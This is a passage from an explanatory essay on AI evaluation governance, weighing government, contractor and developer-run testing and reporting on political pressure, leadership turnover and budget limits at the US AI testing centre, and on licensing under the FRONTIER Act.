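A government evaluator doesn't sell a developer's models or need its fees, and no company can buy it. It can also use classified information, which is why the US nuclear agency tests Anthropic's models itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four options: full government control, government work with contractors, grants to outside groups, and leaving the work to developers. A government could therefore write the secret parts of a test and pay specialists to do the rest.

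But officials can come under political pressure. According to two unnamed former officials cited by the Associated Press, staff at the US testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 8 November 2026). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

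Reuters' earlier report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described an administration plan for a more formal change. Three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a third of what the invented biology programme would cost.

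There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a result, but outsiders can't check because the centre doesn't publish. Its candour is therefore currently harder to judge than METR's. A fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a legal duty to publish would help. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, so an administration that wanted milder reports could put pressure on private evaluators as well as its own.

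*Key Institutional Considerations* suggests it may be wise to keep the licensing body outside government, to protect it from political changes, budget cuts and limits on salaries. A second government could provide a check on the tests. The White House does not control what the UK AI Security Institute publishes, although the institute depends on developers for access to their unreleased models.
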